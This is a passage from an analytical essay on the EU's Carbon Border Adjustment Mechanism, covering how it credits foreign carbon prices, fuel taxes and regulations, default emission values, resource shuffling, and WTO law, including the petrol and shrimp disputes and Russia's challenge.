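The OECD's effective carbon rates use this method. The OECD collects tax rates from laws and government documents, converts fuel duties into amounts per tonne of carbon dioxide, and adds carbon taxes and the price of emission allowances. Boute reports that the rates cover 71 countries. A 2023 extension, the "net effective carbon rate", subtracts government support that makes fossil fuels cheaper.

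Counting fuel taxes can reverse a ranking. Dominioni and Esty compare OECD figures for the Netherlands and South Korea, with the Dutch figures dating from 2012 and covering emissions outside road transport:

| | Explicit carbon price | Energy taxes | Effective carbon price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | €4 | €50 | €54 |
| South Korea | €6 | €4 | €10 |

South Korea is slightly ahead on explicit prices but far behind when energy taxes are included. The figures are old, and EU allowances now cost many times more than they did then, but the comparison shows how much can depend on what counts as a carbon price.

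The World Bank's total carbon price covers more countries, 142 of them, over the years 1991 to 2021. Tax laws are hard to collect for so many places, so Agnolucci and colleagues infer most fuel taxes from prices:

**net fuel tax = retail price − supply cost − VAT − carbon price already included**

Suppose factories pay €110 for a tonne of coal that costs €90 to supply. They can reclaim any VAT, and €5 of the price is a carbon tax collected from the coal company. Subtracting the supply cost and the carbon tax from the price leaves a net fuel tax of €15 per tonne of coal. If the coal releases 2.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide, that is €6 per tonne of carbon dioxide. When a government holds the retail price below the supply cost, the result is negative and counts as a subsidy.

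The total carbon price for a sector is this figure plus the average explicit carbon price. A carbon tax of €20 that covers half of the sector's emissions adds €10, so the total would be €16. ESMAP's *Total Carbon Pricing Energy Subsidy Reform*, a later report from a World Bank energy programme, uses the same concept to study how energy, climate and tax policies combine.

Agnolucci and colleagues found that indirect pricing made up 87% of the global total carbon price in 2021. Explicit prices averaged about $3 per tonne across all the emissions in the study. So the CBAM counts the smaller part of what governments around the world charge for burning fossil fuels.

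The method is good enough to compare countries, but a border credit would require more precision. In the coal example, if the true supply cost were €80 instead of €90, the fuel tax would come to €10 per tonne of carbon dioxide rather than €6.

The data are also weakest where the CBAM would need them. The dataset has no observed retail price in about half of coal cases and 40% of natural gas cases, so it uses the supply cost plus any known taxes as an estimate. This estimate would miss an unrecorded coal subsidy, and coal is the main fuel for much of the world's steel.

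### The case for crediting fuel taxes

Dominioni and Esty argue that the EU should credit indirect carbon prices, as does Boute. If a plant releases 2.0 tonnes of emissions per tonne of steel, all from coal, the €25 duty on coal costs it €20 per tonne of steel. A carbon tax of €10 per tonne of emissions would cost the plant the same and give it the same reason to burn less coal, but the EU would deduct only the carbon tax from the border charge.

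The government could probably get its exporters the deduction by rewriting the duty as a carbon tax, without changing what anyone pays. Other governments have made similar changes for other reasons. Agnolucci and colleagues report that Sweden cut its fuel taxes when it introduced a carbon tax in 1991, and that Uruguay did the same for petrol in 2022. A measure that counts only explicit prices would show a new carbon price in both countries, although part or all of it replaced an older tax.

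Ignoring fuel subsidies creates the opposite error. Suppose a country has a carbon tax of €10 per tonne but also sells coal to steel plants at €25 below cost. The subsidy cancels the tax, but the CBAM might still allow a deduction of €20 per tonne of steel, because Article 9 subtracts only compensation that has "resulted in a reduction of that carbon price". Boute argues that this wording makes it hard to account for general fuel subsidies, since they offset the carbon price without formally reducing it.

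Even under the present rule, EU officials would have to investigate foreign subsidies to catch such cases. Sandbag's *CBAM call for evidence part 3/3 (Art 9)* (2025), a submission from a Brussels climate think tank, points out that support may go to the company that owns a plant rather than the plant itself, and that with state-owned companies it may be built into the whole system. Sandbag wants the EU to count all of this support, which would add a lot of work to a rule whose main attraction is simplicity.

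Dominioni and Esty point out that governments already do a similar calculation when they set countervailing duties, which are extra tariffs on goods that a foreign government has subsidised. Officials study the foreign government's support and calculate how much it is worth for each unit of the product. Converting a fuel tax into a carbon price looks no harder, and Boute agrees that existing methods are adequate for both fuel taxes and fuel subsidies.

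The critics seem right on this point. The Commission's objection was about the equivalence of "non-price" measures, so it doesn't explain why the EU should ignore a tax whose rate anyone can look up. The EU can still say that the charge copies the EU ETS and not its members' energy taxes, but that argument is about the charge's purpose and has little to do with whether conversion is possible.

A consistent version of the reform would not help every exporter, though. Dominioni and Esty want to compare effective carbon prices on both sides of the border, so the EU would have to add its own energy taxes to the charge. With the figures in the table, a Dutch border charge on South Korean goods would be zero using explicit prices but €44 per tonne using effective prices.

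Poorer countries would also benefit unequally. In the last five years of the World Bank data, lower-income countries that import their oil and gas had an average total carbon price of about $10 per tonne. The average for lower-income exporters was about minus $25, because subsidies outweighed taxes.

The gain for plants covered by the CBAM might also be modest. Agnolucci and colleagues found that indirect carbon prices are highest on petrol and diesel, and much lower in industry and power generation. A country that taxes petrol heavily may tax the coal in its blast furnaces lightly or not at all. The EU would therefore need to know the rate each industry pays, because a national average could give steel exporters credit for taxes on motorists.

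Some industrial emissions don't come from burning fuel. Cement kilns release carbon dioxide from limestone, and a fuel tax doesn't cover those emissions. Fertiliser plants use natural gas as a raw material as well as a fuel, and the World Bank's calculation excludes the raw-material use.

The EU would also have to decide which policies count as implicit carbon prices, Dominioni and Esty's term for what a fuel tax imposes. They note that the term has no universally accepted definition, and their own list includes congestion charges that exempt clean cars and a tax on car insurance with a similar exemption. Few people would credit either of these to a tonne of steel, but the EU would have to write a rule that excludes them. The easiest rule would probably be to credit only taxes and subsidies on the fuels that a plant uses, with proof of what the plant paid.

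### Why the argument stops at standards and bans

Neither Dominioni and Esty nor Boute would extend the credit to standards and bans. Dominioni and Esty call this the "wide-open" approach and attribute it to Janet Yellen, then US Treasury secretary. They reject it for now because nobody can observe the marginal cost of a non-price policy, and because that cost differs between companies and sectors. They allow that better methods may change this.

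Boute's reason is that the established measures of carbon prices don't convert regulation into a price. The OECD's effective carbon rates and the World Bank's total carbon price both exclude standards. Agnolucci and colleagues excluded them deliberately, because they thought that treating a standard as a carbon price would misrepresent the incentive it creates and undervalue effects that a price can't have. For example, an efficiency label gives buyers information they lacked.

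There is a serious case for converting regulation into a carbon price. *Principles for Pareto Efficient Border Carbon Adjustment*, an economics working paper, concludes that an efficient border charge should recognise regulation in the same way as explicit carbon prices. ("Pareto efficient" means that no country could be made better off without making another worse off.) The €60 standard raises the cost of making steel just as a tax would, so ignoring it can leave a foreign producer with higher total climate costs than an EU competitor.

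Crediting foreign regulation is hard to fault in principle, but a border official needs a carbon price to apply it. In a summary published by the Green Fiscal Policy Network, economists who have proposed ways of crediting regulation say that the "particularly tricky part is estimating a price when no prices are observed" and that implementation will probably be difficult.

A ban is even harder to convert into a carbon price. Suppose a country closes its coal-fired power stations ten years early. The power companies lose income, and electricity prices may rise for users such as a steel plant. To express this as a carbon price for steel, officials would have to estimate what electricity would have cost if the power stations had stayed open, and then how much of the difference the plant paid. A plant with its own hydroelectric dam might have paid none of it.

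Companies covered by a tradable standard like India's, which the EU already accepts, have invoices for the certificates they buy. Companies that pay a fuel tax have tax bills, which can be converted into a carbon price using only the carbon content of the fuel. The EU could credit both without estimating what would have happened under a different law. To credit an ordinary standard or a ban, it would have to make that estimate, and a different estimate can change the credit from €40 to €300.

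## How foreign regulation still lowers the charge through measured emissions

The EU border charge depends on the emissions released in making a good, and climate regulation usually lowers those emissions. If a law makes a steel plant cut its emissions from 2.0 to 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, the importer needs a quarter fewer certificates, and no EU official has to read the law or put a price on it. Critics of the crediting rule often write as if a performance standard or a technology ban counts for nothing at the border, but Boute argues that they have looked only at the deduction for foreign carbon prices.

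Stern and Lankes made the same point in their report to the G7, which Boute quotes: "carbon content measures reflect the impact of past policies on current emissions". Boute adds that a standard affects a plant's emissions more directly than a carbon price does, because a plant can pay a carbon tax and keep its old furnace running.

### Three plants compared

Suppose three foreign plants each emit 2.0 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. One country has no climate policy. Another has a carbon tax of €30 per tonne, which its plant pays without cutting emissions. The last has the performance standard from the earlier example, so its plant spends €60 per tonne of steel to cut emissions to 1.5 tonnes. At a certificate price of €75.36, the costs per tonne of steel are:

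| | Emissions | Cost at home | Border charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 2.0 tonnes | €0 | €150.72 | €150.72 |
| Carbon tax | 2.0 tonnes | €60 | €90.72 | €150.72 |
| Performance standard | 1.5 tonnes | €60 | €113.04 | €173.04 |

(The importer pays the border charge, but the totals treat it as a cost to the plant, since importers will offer less for steel that carries a higher charge.)

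The standard lowers the border charge by €37.68, the price of half a certificate. Meeting it costs the plant €60, so the plant is €22.32 worse off than if its government had done nothing. The taxed plant has the lowest border charge of the three even though it hasn't cut its emissions. Its government collects €60 on each tonne of steel sold to the EU, at no extra cost to the plant, because the plant would otherwise have paid that money to the EU.

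The regulated plant does badly here because its equipment costs €120 for each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, well above the price of a certificate. If the equipment had cost €30 per tonne of steel, or €60 per tonne avoided, the plant's total would have been €143.04, the lowest in the table. A standard therefore pays for itself on steel sold to the EU if it cuts emissions for less than the certificate price. But the equipment also adds to the cost of the steel the plant sells elsewhere, where it saves no border charge.

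Importers get the full saving even before the charge is fully phased in. With the benchmark of 1.5 tonnes used earlier, an importer in 2026 would owe about €40.50 on a tonne of steel made with 2.0 tonnes of emissions, and about €2.80 if the plant emitted 1.5 tonnes, a saving of about €37.70. The adjustment for free allowances depends on the benchmark, so a plant that cuts its emissions keeps the whole benefit.

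### Would crediting the cost count the same effort twice?

If the EU also deducted the €60 that the regulated plant spent on equipment, the border charge would fall from €113.04 to €53.04, and the plant's total cost, including the equipment, would be €113.04. An EU steelmaker with the same equipment and emissions would pay €60 for the equipment and, once free allowances have ended, €113.04 for allowances. Its total of €173.04 would be €60 more than the foreign plant's. The EU would be covering the cost of an emissions cut that had already lowered the foreign plant's charge.

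Deducting a carbon tax doesn't cause this problem. A plant pays the tax on the tonnes it still emits, and the EU charges for those same tonnes, so without a deduction the plant would pay twice for each one. Money spent on the equipment, by contrast, goes towards avoiding tonnes, and the EU charges nothing for tonnes that aren't emitted. A taxed plant that bought the same equipment couldn't deduct its cost either.

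Espa and Holzer, two trade law scholars whom Boute cites, reply that plants under traditional regulation can still bear a carbon cost twice, through the regulation at home and again at the EU border. Marín Durán, a legal scholar, also objects that the lower charge doesn't reflect everything a producer spends on compliance.

The example of the three plants gives this reply some support. An EU steelmaker that could buy allowances at €75.36 would not normally spend €120 to avoid a tonne, so it would keep emitting 2.0 tonnes and pay €150.72. The regulated foreign plant has no such choice and bears €173.04. The double-credit argument depends on comparing that plant with an EU plant that bought the equipment, but critics can reasonably compare it with one that didn't.

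In the critics' comparison, the lower border charge already offsets €37.68 of the €60 cost, leaving €22.32 unrefunded. Crediting that €22.32 would not count anything twice. Neither would crediting a policy that raises a plant's costs without lowering the emissions the EU counts, such as a coal phase-out that makes a steel plant's electricity more expensive. But both credits would require the kind of cost estimate the EU has declined to make.

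Boute accepts that the lower charge doesn't "do justice" to the full cost of regulation, but defends the EU's choice because the rest of that cost is so hard to calculate. This is a good practical defence, but it doesn't answer the critics' point about unequal cost, though whether that inequality is unlawful is a separate question.

### What someone has to measure

Regulation can lower the charge in this way only if the EU can trust the emissions figures. Under the EU ETS, operators report the emissions of a whole plant, but an importer may buy only a small part of what a plant makes. The European Commission's report *on the application of the Regulation on the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2025) describes how the CBAM therefore assigns emissions to individual products. The rules specify which processes count for each way of making a product. The operator then adds up the emissions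 from energy use and industrial processes up to the point where the product leaves the plant, along with those from the input materials that the rules cover.

Finding an accredited verifier to check the result may be difficult at first, because verifiers have to visit plants all over the world. In *A guide to the EU CBAM*, a report for Sandbag on Chinese exporters, Neder (2026) notes that verification firms already accredited for the EU ETS get fast-track approval and can delegate work in China to Chinese entities. The European Commission (2026) published guidance for verifiers and accreditation bodies on 24 August, almost eight months after the charge began to apply.

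Most large suppliers can provide a figure for their actual emissions. When reporting began in late 2023, only about one importer in ten gave actual emissions. The European Commission found that by the third quarter of 2025, 95% of those importing more than 50 tonnes a year did so. But these reports came before the verification stage, so they don't establish that the figures are accurate.

The method also needs a unit that means the same thing everywhere. Verifiers in China and Germany can both count tonnes of carbon dioxide, whatever laws the plants operate under. But some accounting questions remain even with a common unit. Steelworks melt down offcuts from other factories, known as pre-consumer scrap, and the CBAM has treated this metal as having zero emissions. A foreign plant can therefore lower its reported emissions by using more offcuts. EU producers have to pay for the emissions from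 making such metal, because the EU ETS covers everything the plant emits.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which led to the December 2026 deal, would count the emissions behind these offcuts. It would keep counting scrap from old cars and other used products as zero-emission, to avoid discouraging recycling. This would give plants a new reason to cheat by passing off offcuts as scrap from used products.

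### When a clean plant gets a default value

If the importer uses a default value, the plant's own performance has no effect on the charge. Suppose the regulated plant is in a country whose default value for this steel is 2.0 tonnes before the mark-up. On verified data, the charge would be €113.04 per tonne of steel. With the default value it would be:

- €165.79 in 2026, with a mark-up of 10%
- €180.86 in 2027, with a mark-up of 20%
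- €195.94 from 2028, with a mark-up of 30%

The plant would get nothing for meeting the standard, and its steel would carry a higher charge than steel from the plant that has verified emissions of 2.0 tonnes and faces no policy.

The mark-ups exist because a plant may emit more than its country's average, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues CBAM operational rules*. Without them, importers would save money by using the default for steel from any plant that is dirtier than average. Some still will even with the mark-ups. For example, if a plant emits 2.8 tonnes and the default is 2.6 with the full 30% mark-up included, the importer saves money by using the default.

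EUROMETAL's *Draft CBAM default values act clarifies revision logic* reports that the Commission phased in the mark-ups partly because it expected the number of verifiers to take time to grow, and it wanted importers to be able to use default values in the first years and switch to actual emissions later. The default values are not purely technical. S&P Global's *EU CBAM committee approves revised default, benchmark carbon intensity values* (2025) reports that officials changed several of them after industry objected, before a committee of member states approved them in December 2025.

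Small exporters may never find it worthwhile to switch from default values to measured emissions. For flat steel, Neder estimates that default values can be cheaper for a firm that exports less than 550 tonnes a year in 2026, or less than 350 tonnes in 2034. This is probably because monitoring and verification cost almost as much for a small quantity as for a large one. A small plant that complies with a strict standard could therefore still save money by using default values.

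A nationwide standard should also lower the country's default value, but only once the Commission revises that value. The next review is due by December 2027, according to Mondaq.

Default values could become more common when the charge extends to downstream goods in 2028. A metal part may contain materials from several countries, and its maker may be unable to get verified data from every supplier. For certain goods with inputs from different sectors, the European Commission proposed using default values without a mark-up. This would spare importers a penalty for data they can't get, but it would also give them less reason to look for cleaner suppliers. EUbusiness' summary of the final deal, *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026), mentions no general change to default values for goods other than electricity.

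### Emissions from electricity

As with steel, the charge on aluminium and hydrogen leaves out emissions from the electricity that the plant uses. This matters most for aluminium, which takes roughly 15 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne to make. If that electricity comes from coal plants that emit 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, each tonne of aluminium causes 13.5 tonnes of emissions, which would cost about €1,017 at the certificate price if the charge covered them. Because it doesn't, a government that replaced those coal plants with hydroelectric dams would not lower the charge on its aluminium.

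The charge on cement and fertilisers does cover emissions from the electricity used to make them. These are usually calculated from a default value based on the average emissions of the country's grid, so a law that makes power companies build wind farms will gradually lower the charge on that country's cement. The European Commission considered using the EU's own grid average instead, but rejected it because it would not have reflected progress abroad. However, electricity typically adds no more than 10% to the direct emissions of these goods. Cleaner power therefore lowers the charge on cement and fertilisers, where its effect on emissions is small, but not on aluminium, where the effect can be very large. The Commission plans to assess in 2027 whether to include electricity emissions for the remaining goods.

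The December 2026 deal improves the treatment of electricity that the EU imports directly. Under the 2023 law, the default value for imported power reflected only generation from fossil fuels. A country that got half its electricity from coal plants emitting 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour and half from dams would therefore have had a default value of 0.9 tonnes. The European Commission's proposed method averages all sources, which lowers the value to 0.45 tonnes and the charge from €67.82 to €33.91 per megawatt-hour.

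Tank Storage's *EU Strengthens CBAM Rules*, a trade-press report on the proposal, says these default values would fall by more than 30% on average, and by up to 60% for some countries, such as Ukraine. The proposal would also make it easier to declare actual emissions, because importers would no longer have to show that the network was free of congestion when the power crossed it, a requirement that had proved very difficult to meet. EUbusiness reports that the deal includes a revised method for electricity, and the Commission had proposed applying it to imports from 1 January 2026. A neighbouring country's renewable energy quota could then lower the charge on its power exports without anyone working out what the quota costs per tonne.

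### When only the clean goods go to the EU

A producer can also lower its border charge by changing where it sells. Suppose a company owns a plant that emits 1.5 tonnes per tonne of steel and another that emits 2.0. Each makes 1,000 tonnes of steel a year, and the company sells 1,000 tonnes to the EU, half from each plant. The charge is €131,880. If the company fills all its EU orders from the cleaner plant and sells the other plant's steel elsewhere, the charge falls to €113,040, although the two plants still emit 3,500 tonnes in total.

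This practice, known as resource shuffling, is most useful to a company or country with both clean and dirty plants. A country where a strict standard had already cleaned up every plant would have little to rearrange. But the EU can't tell from measured emissions alone whether steel comes from such a country or from the one clean plant in a country with hardly any regulation.

Neder estimates that CBAM fees on Chinese exports will reach €1,385 million a year after the full phase-in in 2034 if the exports have the national average emissions. If China reserves its cleanest products for the EU, the estimate falls to €303 million, or 78% less. This would be quite easy for flat steel, because the exports covered by the CBAM are only 0.8% of China's production. Neder's scenario includes innovative new plants, so some of the saving could come with real cuts in emissions. The rest could come from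 redirecting existing clean steel to EU customers.

Some evidence suggests that cleaner exporters are already benefiting. The European Commission cites a study of India's steel trade with the EU by Vriz, Cojoianu and colleagues. Firms with emissions close to or below the EU average kept export volumes stable and raised prices by about 2% to 3%, while high-emission firms' prices fell by around 9%. These price differences give firms a reason to invest in cleaner production, but also to redirect their existing output, and the study doesn't show which they will do.

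The European Commission lists redirection among the practices that could undermine the CBAM, at least where a country makes no effort to clean up the rest of its production. Two weeks before the proposal was published, Carbon Pulse's *EU plans default emissions values for countries seen dodging CBAM, lawmaker says* (2025) reported that companies from countries with significant avoidance would have to use default values. The proposal itself was milder and would let the Commission require importers of a particular good from a particular country to provide extra proof before they use actual emissions, if there is enough evidence of a high risk of abuse. The Commission would have to act within three months of finding that evidence.

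Other parts of the proposal deal with false declarations, such as selling steel from the dirty plant with the clean plant's paperwork. Authorities could ask for proof that the declared plant made the goods in the declared period. For some goods whose emissions vary a lot between plants, importers would have to include that proof in every declaration. The proposal also defines a new form of circumvention, in which a company artificially rearranges its supply chain to get a lower default value.

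The December deal keeps the general approach. EUbusiness says it improves traceability and tackles "evidence-based abuse", and Reuters reports that it gives the Commission ways to tighten enforcement. Neither outlet gives figures for how much redirection the new powers might prevent.

Proof of origin will help against false paperwork, but it won't stop a company from redirecting its clean steel to the EU, because that company has declared everything correctly. Forcing its importers to use default values would remove the gain from redirection, but also the credit a plant had earned by cutting its emissions. To treat such a plant fairly, officials would need to know whether the country is cleaning up its other plants too, including those that sell nothing to the EU. They would probably have to look at its climate laws to find out.

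## Whether trade and climate law require the EU to credit other policies

No treaty lists the foreign climate policies that a border charge must credit. The main legal limit on the CBAM is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the World Trade Organization's (WTO) treaty on trade in goods. Online access to an AI model would probably come under the WTO's separate agreement on services. When one WTO member challenges another's trade measure under the GATT, a panel first asks whether the measure treats some goods worse than others. If it does, the panel asks whether one of the treaty's exceptions excuses the difference. No panel has yet ruled on the CBAM, so lawyers argue mostly from two older disputes, about petrol and shrimp.

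### Equal treatment

Under GATT Article I, a member that gives an advantage to one country's goods must give the same advantage unconditionally to "like" goods from every other member. Panels judge likeness mainly by physical properties, uses, consumer tastes and customs classification. By these criteria, steel made with low emissions is probably "like" steel made with high emissions.

The deduction for foreign carbon prices looks like such an advantage. In the first example, two plants had the same emissions, but only the importer buying from the plant with the carbon tax got a deduction.

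A GATT panel considered a similar case in 1952. Belgium imposed a levy on foreign goods bought by public bodies, but exempted goods from countries whose family allowance systems met its requirements. Norway and Denmark complained, and the panel found the law inconsistent with Article I.

The EU can reply that every country can earn the deduction on the same terms, and that the carbon payments on both shipments are equal once the foreign tax is included. This is reasonable, but Belgium could presumably have made a similar argument, that producers in the exempt countries already paid for family allowances at home.

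Article III of the GATT requires equal treatment of imported and domestic goods. The EU designed the CBAM with this rule in mind, so an importer of steel pays the same price per tonne of emissions as an EU steelmaker, with a deduction to reflect the steelmaker's free allowances. A complainant would probably look for unequal treatment in the detailed rules. For example, an EU plant always pays on its own monitored emissions, while an importer without verified data pays on a default value with a mark-up.

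There is also a dispute about whether the CBAM is a tariff or the border equivalent of a domestic tax. Garg (2026), in *The EU CBAM is taken to the WTO*, an explainer for the Indian magazine Down To Earth, notes that Article II of GATT commits WTO members not to charge duties above agreed maximum rates. GATT does let a country charge imports the equivalent of a tax on its own products. But the EU ETS makes plants hand over allowances, and it isn't obvious that this is a tax on steel. If a panel decided that it wasn't, the CBAM could breach the EU's tariff commitments regardless of which foreign policies it credited.

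### The environmental exceptions

Article XX can excuse a breach of any of these rules. One of its exceptions covers measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". Another covers measures related to conserving exhaustible natural resources, provided the country also restricts its own production or consumption. The EU could cite the EU ETS as its domestic restriction.

Neither exception covers protecting domestic industry from competition, so the EU has to defend the CBAM as a climate measure. EU officials call it a "climate-oriented, environmental policy tool" in *EU Statements as delivered at the DSB meeting, 24 July 2026* (EEAS, 2026). The equal-payment argument explains why the EU doesn't credit foreign standards, but it fits this defence a little awkwardly because it is mainly about fair competition. To connect it to the climate, the EU has to argue that unequal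 payments cause leakage.

A measure that fits an exception must also satisfy the opening clause of Article XX, which forbids a country from applying the measure in a way that causes "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail", or as a disguised restriction on trade. The United States lost both older disputes on this clause, and a dispute over the crediting rule would probably be decided on it too.

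### The petrol case

*US-Gasoline* concerned American rules, in effect from 1995, that were meant to keep ordinary petrol no dirtier than it had been in 1990. Most American refiners could use the quality of their own 1990 petrol as a baseline, and could estimate it if their records were incomplete. Importers generally had to use the 1990 national average.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that average petrol in 1990 scored 100 on a pollution index. An American refinery whose petrol scored 110 that year could go on selling petrol at 110, but a Venezuelan refinery with identical petrol had to bring its score down to 100.

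Venezuela and Brazil complained, and a panel found a breach of Article III. The United States argued that it couldn't offer foreign refineries individual baselines, because its officials would struggle to check foreign records and trace each shipment to a refinery.

In 1996 the Appellate Body, which hears appeals from WTO panels, accepted that the rules were related to conserving clean air but rejected the administrative argument for treating foreign refiners differently. It pointed to "established techniques" for checking data on imported goods, and found that the United States had not adequately explored cooperation with the Venezuelan and Brazilian governments. The United States had also exempted its own refiners from the standard baseline because of the cost, without considering what that baseline would cost foreign refiners. In 1997 the United States changed the rules to let foreign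 refineries apply for individual baselines.

### The shrimp case

Shrimp trawlers can drown sea turtles in their nets. The United States required its own trawlers to use turtle excluder devices, grids that guide turtles out through an opening. A 1989 law banned shrimp imports from countries that the US government had not certified as protecting turtles. Countries whose trawling put turtles at risk could qualify under the law by providing comparable protection, but in practice officials certified them only if they required the same devices.

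India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand brought the complaint known as *US-Shrimp*. In 1998 the Appellate Body agreed that sea turtles were an exhaustible natural resource and that the law was related to conserving them. But it objected to how the United States had applied the law:

- The United States had used an embargo to make other countries adopt "essentially the same" programme as its own, without asking whether it suited conditions there.
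- It banned shrimp caught with an approved device if the country lacked certification, although that shrimp had been caught in the way the law wanted.
- It had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but had made no serious attempt at one with the complainants.
- Countries in the Caribbean region had three years to adapt, while the complainants had about four months.
- Officials refused certification without a hearing or written reasons.

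The United States kept the law but revised its guidelines in 1999 so that a country could be certified without requiring the devices if its own programme was comparably effective. US officials also began to admit individual shipments from uncertified countries if the catch had been made with the devices, and opened talks on protecting turtles in the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia.

Malaysia challenged the revised scheme, arguing that the United States was still setting conditions unilaterally. The Appellate Body rejected the challenge in 2001. It held that a requirement of comparable effectiveness left exporting countries enough flexibility, and that the United States was required to negotiate in good faith but not to reach an agreement.

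### What the rulings mean for the CBAM

Boute lists Ingo Venzke and Geraldo Vidigal, Espa and Holzer, and Marín Durán among the legal scholars who object that the EU rewards countries for copying its own policy. Their argument resembles the 1998 shrimp ruling. In their view, crediting only a carbon price is like accepting only one device for protecting turtles.

Boute replies that the charge already credits the standards where they lower measured emissions, and that there is no established method for converting the rest of their cost into a carbon price.

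The CBAM's use of measured emissions fits the 2001 shrimp ruling quite well. Under the original US scheme, a trawler that protected turtles got no credit for it if its country was uncertified. Under the CBAM, goods from a plant with lower verified emissions face a lower charge, wherever the plant is and whatever law made it cleaner. If "effectiveness" means tonnes of carbon dioxide avoided, the EU measures it directly.

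The EU's treatment of costs is harder to defend. In the comparison of three plants, the plant with the performance standard emitted less than the taxed plant but paid more in total. In later cases, the Appellate Body asked whether the reason for unequal treatment was rationally connected to the measure's aim. The EU's treatment of the regulated plant is easy to justify if the aim is to charge for emissions, but harder if the aim is to prevent leakage, because the cost of regulation can also cause leakage.

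Boute's argument about conversion relies on the reasoning in *US-Gasoline*. The United States lost that case in 1996 partly because it could have used known techniques to check foreign refiners' data. The EU's difficulty is more basic, because even complete data wouldn't determine which carbon price to use, so its position is stronger than the United States' was.

But the United States also lost because it hadn't tried hard enough to cooperate with other governments. The EU would need to show that it had explored ways to recognise foreign regulation. Its own law doesn't help it show this, because it provides for crediting agreements only with countries that have "carbon pricing mechanisms".

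The shrimp rulings don't require a price either. US officials compared turtle programmes by their effectiveness, without calculating the cost per turtle saved. A complainant could ask why the EU can't do the same, especially as it already compares whole sets of climate and energy laws when deciding whether to exempt a neighbour's electricity. The EU could answer that such a comparison is too crude for the charge on steel. Finding two countries' rules comparable doesn't determine how many euros to deduct, and exempting the steel altogether could let a dirty plant pay nothing.

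### Where the EU's position is weaker

The EU would find it harder to defend its refusal to credit fuel taxes. The OECD and the World Bank already use a technique for counting them, so the EU can't argue that none exists. Boute argues that amending the CBAM to count these taxes would reduce the risk of breaching trade law. The EU would probably have to argue from symmetry that it needn't credit foreign fuel taxes because it doesn't add its own energy taxes to the charge on imports.

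Default values could also be challenged under trade law, because they resemble the standard baseline in *US-Gasoline*. Any importer can avoid them by supplying verified data, whereas most foreign refiners had no alternative to the baseline. But this defence depends on whether verification is available in practice. If small exporters can't find or afford a verifier, the EU can't argue that using measured emissions gives them credit for the regulation they follow.

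### If governments agree on a conversion method

If the OECD-hosted forum on climate policies agreed on a method that valued the €60 equipment standard at €40 for each tonne still emitted, the EU could no longer say that converting a standard into a carbon price was impossible. A country that wants credit for its standards therefore has a reason to get a method accepted in the forum before it brings a case.

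A published method might not be enough. The techniques in *US-Gasoline* were already commonly used in international trade, whereas an OECD model designed to compare whole countries might never have produced a figure for a single steel plant. Agreement among more than 60 governments would count for more, particularly if some of them had started using the method at their own borders.

Even then, the EU might not have to deduct the full amount. It could argue that the equipment had already lowered the charge, and that EU plants get no refund for meeting EU standards. A panel would have to decide whether these reasons justified the unequal treatment, and could no longer settle the question easily by citing practical difficulty.

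### The argument from the Paris Agreement

Critics also argue that the crediting rule conflicts with climate law. Under Article 4.2 of the Paris Agreement, each country prepares its own climate targets and pursues domestic policies to meet them. The agreement also repeats the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities" from the 1992 UN climate convention. Under this principle, all countries should act, but richer countries with a larger share of past emissions should generally do more.

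The CBAM applies the same carbon price to imports from rich and poor countries. Because it credits only carbon pricing, it also pressures countries to choose that policy over others. As Boute notes, some developing countries lack the institutions to run an emissions trading system, so a rule that pushes them into one could produce worse climate policy.

The EU can reply that every country remains free to choose its own climate policy. The Paris Agreement doesn't promise access to the EU market on particular terms, and the charge affects only goods sold there. *Recognizing Third-Country Carbon Prices Under the European CBAM* (Fischer and Mehling, 2026), a commentary from an MIT research centre, cites an estimate that such goods commonly make up 1% to 6% of a country's output. But a country's choice of a policy other than a carbon price may be expensive for a plant that sells mostly to the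 EU.

A WTO panel can't enforce the Paris Agreement, but it can use the agreement to interpret GATT. In *US-Shrimp*, the Appellate Body consulted environmental treaties when it decided that turtles were an exhaustible natural resource. A panel could similarly consider the Paris Agreement's principle of differentiated responsibilities when deciding whether the "same conditions" prevail in Germany and in a country without the staff to run a carbon market.

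Article 3.5 of the 1992 climate convention says that climate measures, including unilateral ones, should not be a means of "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination". GATT Article XX uses the same wording, so the convention doesn't give the critics a stricter test than trade law does. The argument from climate law is therefore more likely to strengthen a trade complaint than to succeed on its own.

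A related objection is that CBAM revenue from poorer countries' exports goes into the EU budget, which Fischer and Mehling think is hard to reconcile with the Paris Agreement. If a plant pays €10 per tonne at home, the importer of its goods owes the EU another €65.36 per tonne. Fischer and Mehling suggest ways for exporting countries to close this gap and keep the money, such as having exporters buy extra allowances at home. But all their main options use carbon pricing or carbon credits, so they would do little for a country that relies on standards.

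### Relief for the least developed countries

The case for differentiated treatment is strongest for the least developed countries, a UN category for the poorest economies. They have contributed little to climate change, and few of them have a carbon price to deduct. The fixed costs of monitoring and verification are also a heavy burden for small exporters. Fischer and Mehling propose a "targeted derogation", a limited exemption from the normal rules, for these countries.

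If the EU exempted a country, a company might build a high-emission plant there to supply the EU, which is the kind of leakage the CBAM is supposed to prevent. Limiting the exemption to a fixed quantity of goods would reduce that risk. The EU could instead collect the charge and return the revenue to the country's government. The plant would then still have a reason to cut its emissions, but its sales might fall.

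Exempting the least developed countries would itself treat trading partners unequally. The Enabling Clause, a 1979 GATT decision that allows special treatment for these countries, would help the EU defend the exemption, but lawyers could dispute whether the clause covers a carbon charge.

So far the EU has offered these countries help instead of an exemption. In the preamble to the 2023 law, it promises them technical assistance and support for cutting industrial emissions. The 50-tonne threshold spares some of their exporters, but only if the EU importer buys very little from all countries combined. Mohammed Chahim, who led the European Parliament's environment committee on the latest amendments, acknowledged that the EU and the least developed countries might both gain from recognising other forms of carbon pricing. But according to Fischer and Mehling, he first wanted a thorough assessment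 of the risks and the data it would require.

### Russia's complaint

Russia brought the first formal WTO challenge to the CBAM. The Climate Litigation Database dates Russia's request for consultations to 12 May 2025. Russia cites GATT, the WTO agreements on subsidies and import licensing, and the terms on which several EU members joined the WTO. According to S&P Global, Russia calls the CBAM and the EU ETS discriminatory measures adopted "under the pretext of climate policy" in its request.

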